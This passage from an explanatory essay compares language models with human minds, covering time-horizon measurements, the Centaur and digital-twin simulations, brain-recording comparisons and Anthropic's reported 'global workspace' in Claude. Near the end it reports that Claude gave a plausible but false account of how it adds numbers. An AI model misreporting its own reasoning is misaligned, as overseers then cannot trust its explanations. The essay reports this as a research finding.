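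Astra also took notes in a way few people would. It invented a compressed notation for each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a move it planned to make. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike most situations people face.

### Long tasks and short ones

A person who can do a difficult five-hour job can usually be trusted with a half-hour one. Models are less predictable. METR, the organisation that ran the trial with experienced programmers, measures this with "time horizons". It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. It fits a curve of this form:

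P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In December 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take people 4 hours 49 minutes, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take people 27 minutes. On the curve through these estimates, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third, and a 95% success rate would require tasks of about two minutes.

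Long tasks go wrong more often because they offer more chances to make a mistake. If the model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of work, its success rate on a task of length t would be 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon would then be about a third of h, or 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is much shorter, so the model seems to fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, and to complete some long ones that happen to suit it. This is the same unevenness as in the AGI score, but within one kind of work.

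METR had few very long tasks, and its margin of error for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty. The best models have since become too capable for its tests to measure well, so newer figures are even less certain. Having the same curve for individual people would also help, because their abilities are uneven too.

### Predicting what people choose

Some researchers train models to behave like people, including when people do badly. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt, a model called Centaur, which they described in "A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition" (*Nature*, 2025). They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including over ten million choices by more than 60,000 people, and trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 further on that text.

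The researchers tested Centaur by having it predict the choices of people whose data wasn't used to train it. Its average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the option the person chose, compared with about 57% for the psychologists' models. It predicted choices better than those models in all but one of the experiments. It also predicted choices fairly well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure.

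Critics doubt that good predictions make Centaur a model of the mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could repeat 256 digits in a memory test where people can usually repeat about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some experiments with an order to choose a particular option. Centaur often kept giving the answers that suited the original experiment, so it may have been relying on patterns in the data that had little to do with the task.

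Sarah Schröder and colleagues (2025) report a related weakness in language models in "Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology". They changed a few words in descriptions of moral dilemmas to give them quite different meanings. People's ratings changed a good deal, but those of several models, including Centaur, changed much less. Centaur is therefore impressive at predicting the results of familiar kinds of experiment, but much less reliable as a substitute for people in new ones.

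### Simulating a thousand individuals

Centaur imitates people in general, but in "Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People" (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to imitate particular people. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model, GPT-4o, and asked it to answer surveys as that person would.

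People aren't perfectly consistent, so the researchers had participants answer the same questions again two weeks later. On a large survey of social attitudes, participants matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, and the simulations matched them about 69% of the time. The often-quoted figure of 85% is the simulations' rate divided by the participants' rate. Simulations given only a person's basic demographic details scored 71% on the same scale, so the interview added about 14 points. The simulations were less accurate for games in which people share or invest money.

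A simulation can match many of people's answers without capturing how individuals differ. If 70% of people answer yes to a question, a simulation that answers yes for everybody will be right 70% of the time, even though it uses no information about any individual. Correlation is a stricter measure because it depends on whether the simulations differ from one another in the same way as the people do.

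In a later project at Columbia University, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" from people's answers to over 500 questions and tested them in 19 new studies. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers were less varied. The project differed from Park's study in using questionnaires instead of interviews and asking about many other subjects, but it still suggests that models are better at imitating the typical person than a particular one. This is roughly what one would expect from the diary example, in which the text leaves out most of what is in the writer's brain.

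### Comparisons with brain recordings

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model works as a person does, so researchers also compare its internal activity with recordings from brains. They usually play or show the same text to a person and to a model. For each word, the model produces a long list of numbers, a. The researchers then look for weights w that turn this list into a prediction of the signal y at one place in the brain:

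ŷ = w · a + c

They fit w and the constant c on part of the text and test them on the rest. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded signals, often divided by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows.

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models in this way in 2021. On one set of brain scans, the best model's score was close to the maximum, and models that predicted the next word better generally predicted brain activity better too. In 2025 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported a similarity in timing, using recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients who listened to a half-hour story. In language areas, the model's earlier layers best matched the brain's earlier responses to a word, and its later layers matched later responses. Binz and colleagues also found that training Centaur on people's choices made its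 internal activity better at predicting brain scans, though its training included no scans.

Some of this likeness may be due to the method. In "What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?" (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the data from the 2021 study. If researchers divide the text at random into training and test data, neighbouring moments end up in both, and their brain signals are similar because these signals change slowly. With this kind of split, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. Sentence length and word position explained the apparent success of untrained models.

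The likeness may also be limited to language. "From Language to Cognition" (Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tracked models through their training. Their match with the brain's language areas rose early, as the models learned grammar, then levelled off while the models kept gaining knowledge and reasoning skills. People do most of their reasoning outside those areas, so the result doesn't rule out a match elsewhere in the brain.

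Even a perfect score would not show how the model and the brain produce their activity. If both keep track of what a sentence is about, the activity of one can predict the activity of the other, just as the time on a digital clock can predict the position of a mechanical clock's hands.

### A workspace inside Claude

Experiments that change a model's internal activity can give stronger evidence. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic described a structure in their Claude models that resembles a "global workspace". According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, specialised systems do most of the brain's work unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all of these systems. People can then talk about that information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

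Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began by looking for things the model was ready to put into words. A language model passes each token through many layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, h. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change in h would affect the model's final layer, at that token and later ones, and averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

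J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying a layer's activity by J_ℓ and applying the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say at some point. Averaging J_ℓ across texts removes effects peculiar to any one text. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, and they call the part of the activity it picks out the J-space. At any layer, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

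The next experiments tested whether the model also uses these words in its reasoning. When Claude had to copy out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens, although neither was in the sentence. When it had to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before Claude named it, and replacing that pattern with the one for "rugby" changed its answer to "rugby". The researchers also split the model's representations of various concepts into a J-space part and a much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

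*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example especially close to the human division between deliberate and automatic processes. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then said that the passage was in French and gave the country's old currency as the franc, but when it simply continued the text, it kept writing in Spanish. Similarly, when the researchers removed the main contents of the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently but became worse at problems that require several steps of reasoning.

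Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, call this a landmark. They think a workspace may be a general solution that brains and machines both arrive at when they need to reason flexibly. But they and Gurnee and colleagues list many differences:

- The brain keeps a thought active through loops of connections between regions. A transformer's activity goes through its layers once per token, and it can continue a train of thought for longer only by writing tokens and reading them back.
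- Human working memory holds three or four items and fades within seconds. Claude's J-space can hold about 25 active words, which seem to represent around six separate ideas, and the model can look back at anything earlier in the text.
- People think partly in images and movements, whereas the J-space consists of words or pieces of words. This could be a fact about Claude or a result of using a method that only finds words.
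- Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.
- The workspace was already there before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant. At that stage it didn't seem to favour any one point of view, while in people conscious thought and a sense of self are hard to separate.

In a commentary in the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning while others aren't, and they think the evidence for this is strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared rules for what enters it. The strongest is that the stream is also a workspace as the theory describes it, connecting separate specialised systems. They find the evidence for a single stream suggestive but incomplete. One reason for caution is that the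 lens selects patterns by their effect on the model's output, so it was likely to find influential ones.

Anthropic was studying its own models and invited these commentaries, so independent checks matter. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model, and concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question. They make a narrower claim about how Claude uses information, and in that respect Claude does seem to share something with people that its designers didn't build in.

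### How much language a model and a child receive

Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model Centaur is built on, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is about 110,000 times the 100 million words a child might hear by age 13.

Much of this difference may arise because the models learn far more than a 13-year-old knows, including tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages. The BabyLM challenge, which the linguist Alex Warstadt and others started in 2023, tests how well models can learn from about as much language as a child encounters, with a limit of 100 million words. On the contest's tests, which are largely about grammar, the first year's best entries did better than some models trained on trillions of words. Their training data included written text, though, and they went through it many times, which children don't do with everything they hear.

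Children also see and touch the things people talk about. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a small network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one child from six months to two years old. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that by the age of four a child has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models get from text. He is probably right about the raw quantity, but children who are born blind also learn to talk, so sight can't be the main reason people need so few words.

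People keep learning throughout their lives, while a model's connection strengths normally stay fixed once its developers release it. Within a single task, however, a model can learn more quickly than a person. Astra learned new games in fewer actions than people did, but only after far more training than any person could have.

### Partly human minds or alien imitators?

One interpretation is that language models are partly human-like minds. They learned to predict what people write, and the most efficient way to do that may be to reproduce some of the thinking behind it. This would explain their similarities to brain recordings and to a mental workspace. Their gaps in memory and perception would then be missing parts of a broadly familiar mind.

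The other reading is that today's models are alien systems that have learned to imitate human output, much as a sober actor can play a drunk. Yudkowsky made the best argument for this in "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" (2023). Predicting text can require different abilities from writing it. For instance, someone can easily write down two large prime numbers and their product, but if the product comes first in the text, predicting the primes means factorising it. Training on such a task doesn't limit a system to human ability or human methods.

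Models' mistakes give some support to this second view. Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden text was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. A person who knows the rule would also find a likely sentence easier, but could decode either by following the steps. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found that some earlier models fell for the same trick questions as people, while ChatGPT mostly avoided them, so in this case at least, a human-like weakness mostly disappeared as models improved.

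Other findings fit either reading. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds two numbers, they found one pathway that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. Its actual method isn't the one people learn, but people also give plausible, false accounts of their own thinking. Dehaene and Naccache cite experiments in which people confidently explain choices they never made.

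On the evidence so far, the concepts that today's models use and some of the ways they organise them seem fairly human, while their memory, their education and the pattern of their abilities do not. "Alien" is too strong a word for a system that plans with words such as "soccer" and "seven", but success at imitating people is weak evidence of a human-like mind, because training rewards imitation.

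Better evidence would come from situations where models have no human example to copy. ARC Prize recorded how people explored its games, so researchers could check whether a model tries the same wrong ideas in the same order as people did before finding the right one. Doing so in games unlike anything in its training data would support the first reading, while reaching the same score through quite different mistakes would support the second.

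Another useful experiment would be to train a transformer on data that contains no human thought, such as protein sequences or the moves of a simulated game, and then look for a workspace. The Jacobian lens would need some changes, since such a model has no words to report. If a workspace appeared, Claude's workspace would probably be a solution that different systems reach independently, like wings in birds and bats. If one appeared only in models trained on human writing, that would suggest they had learned part of the structure of human thought from that writing.
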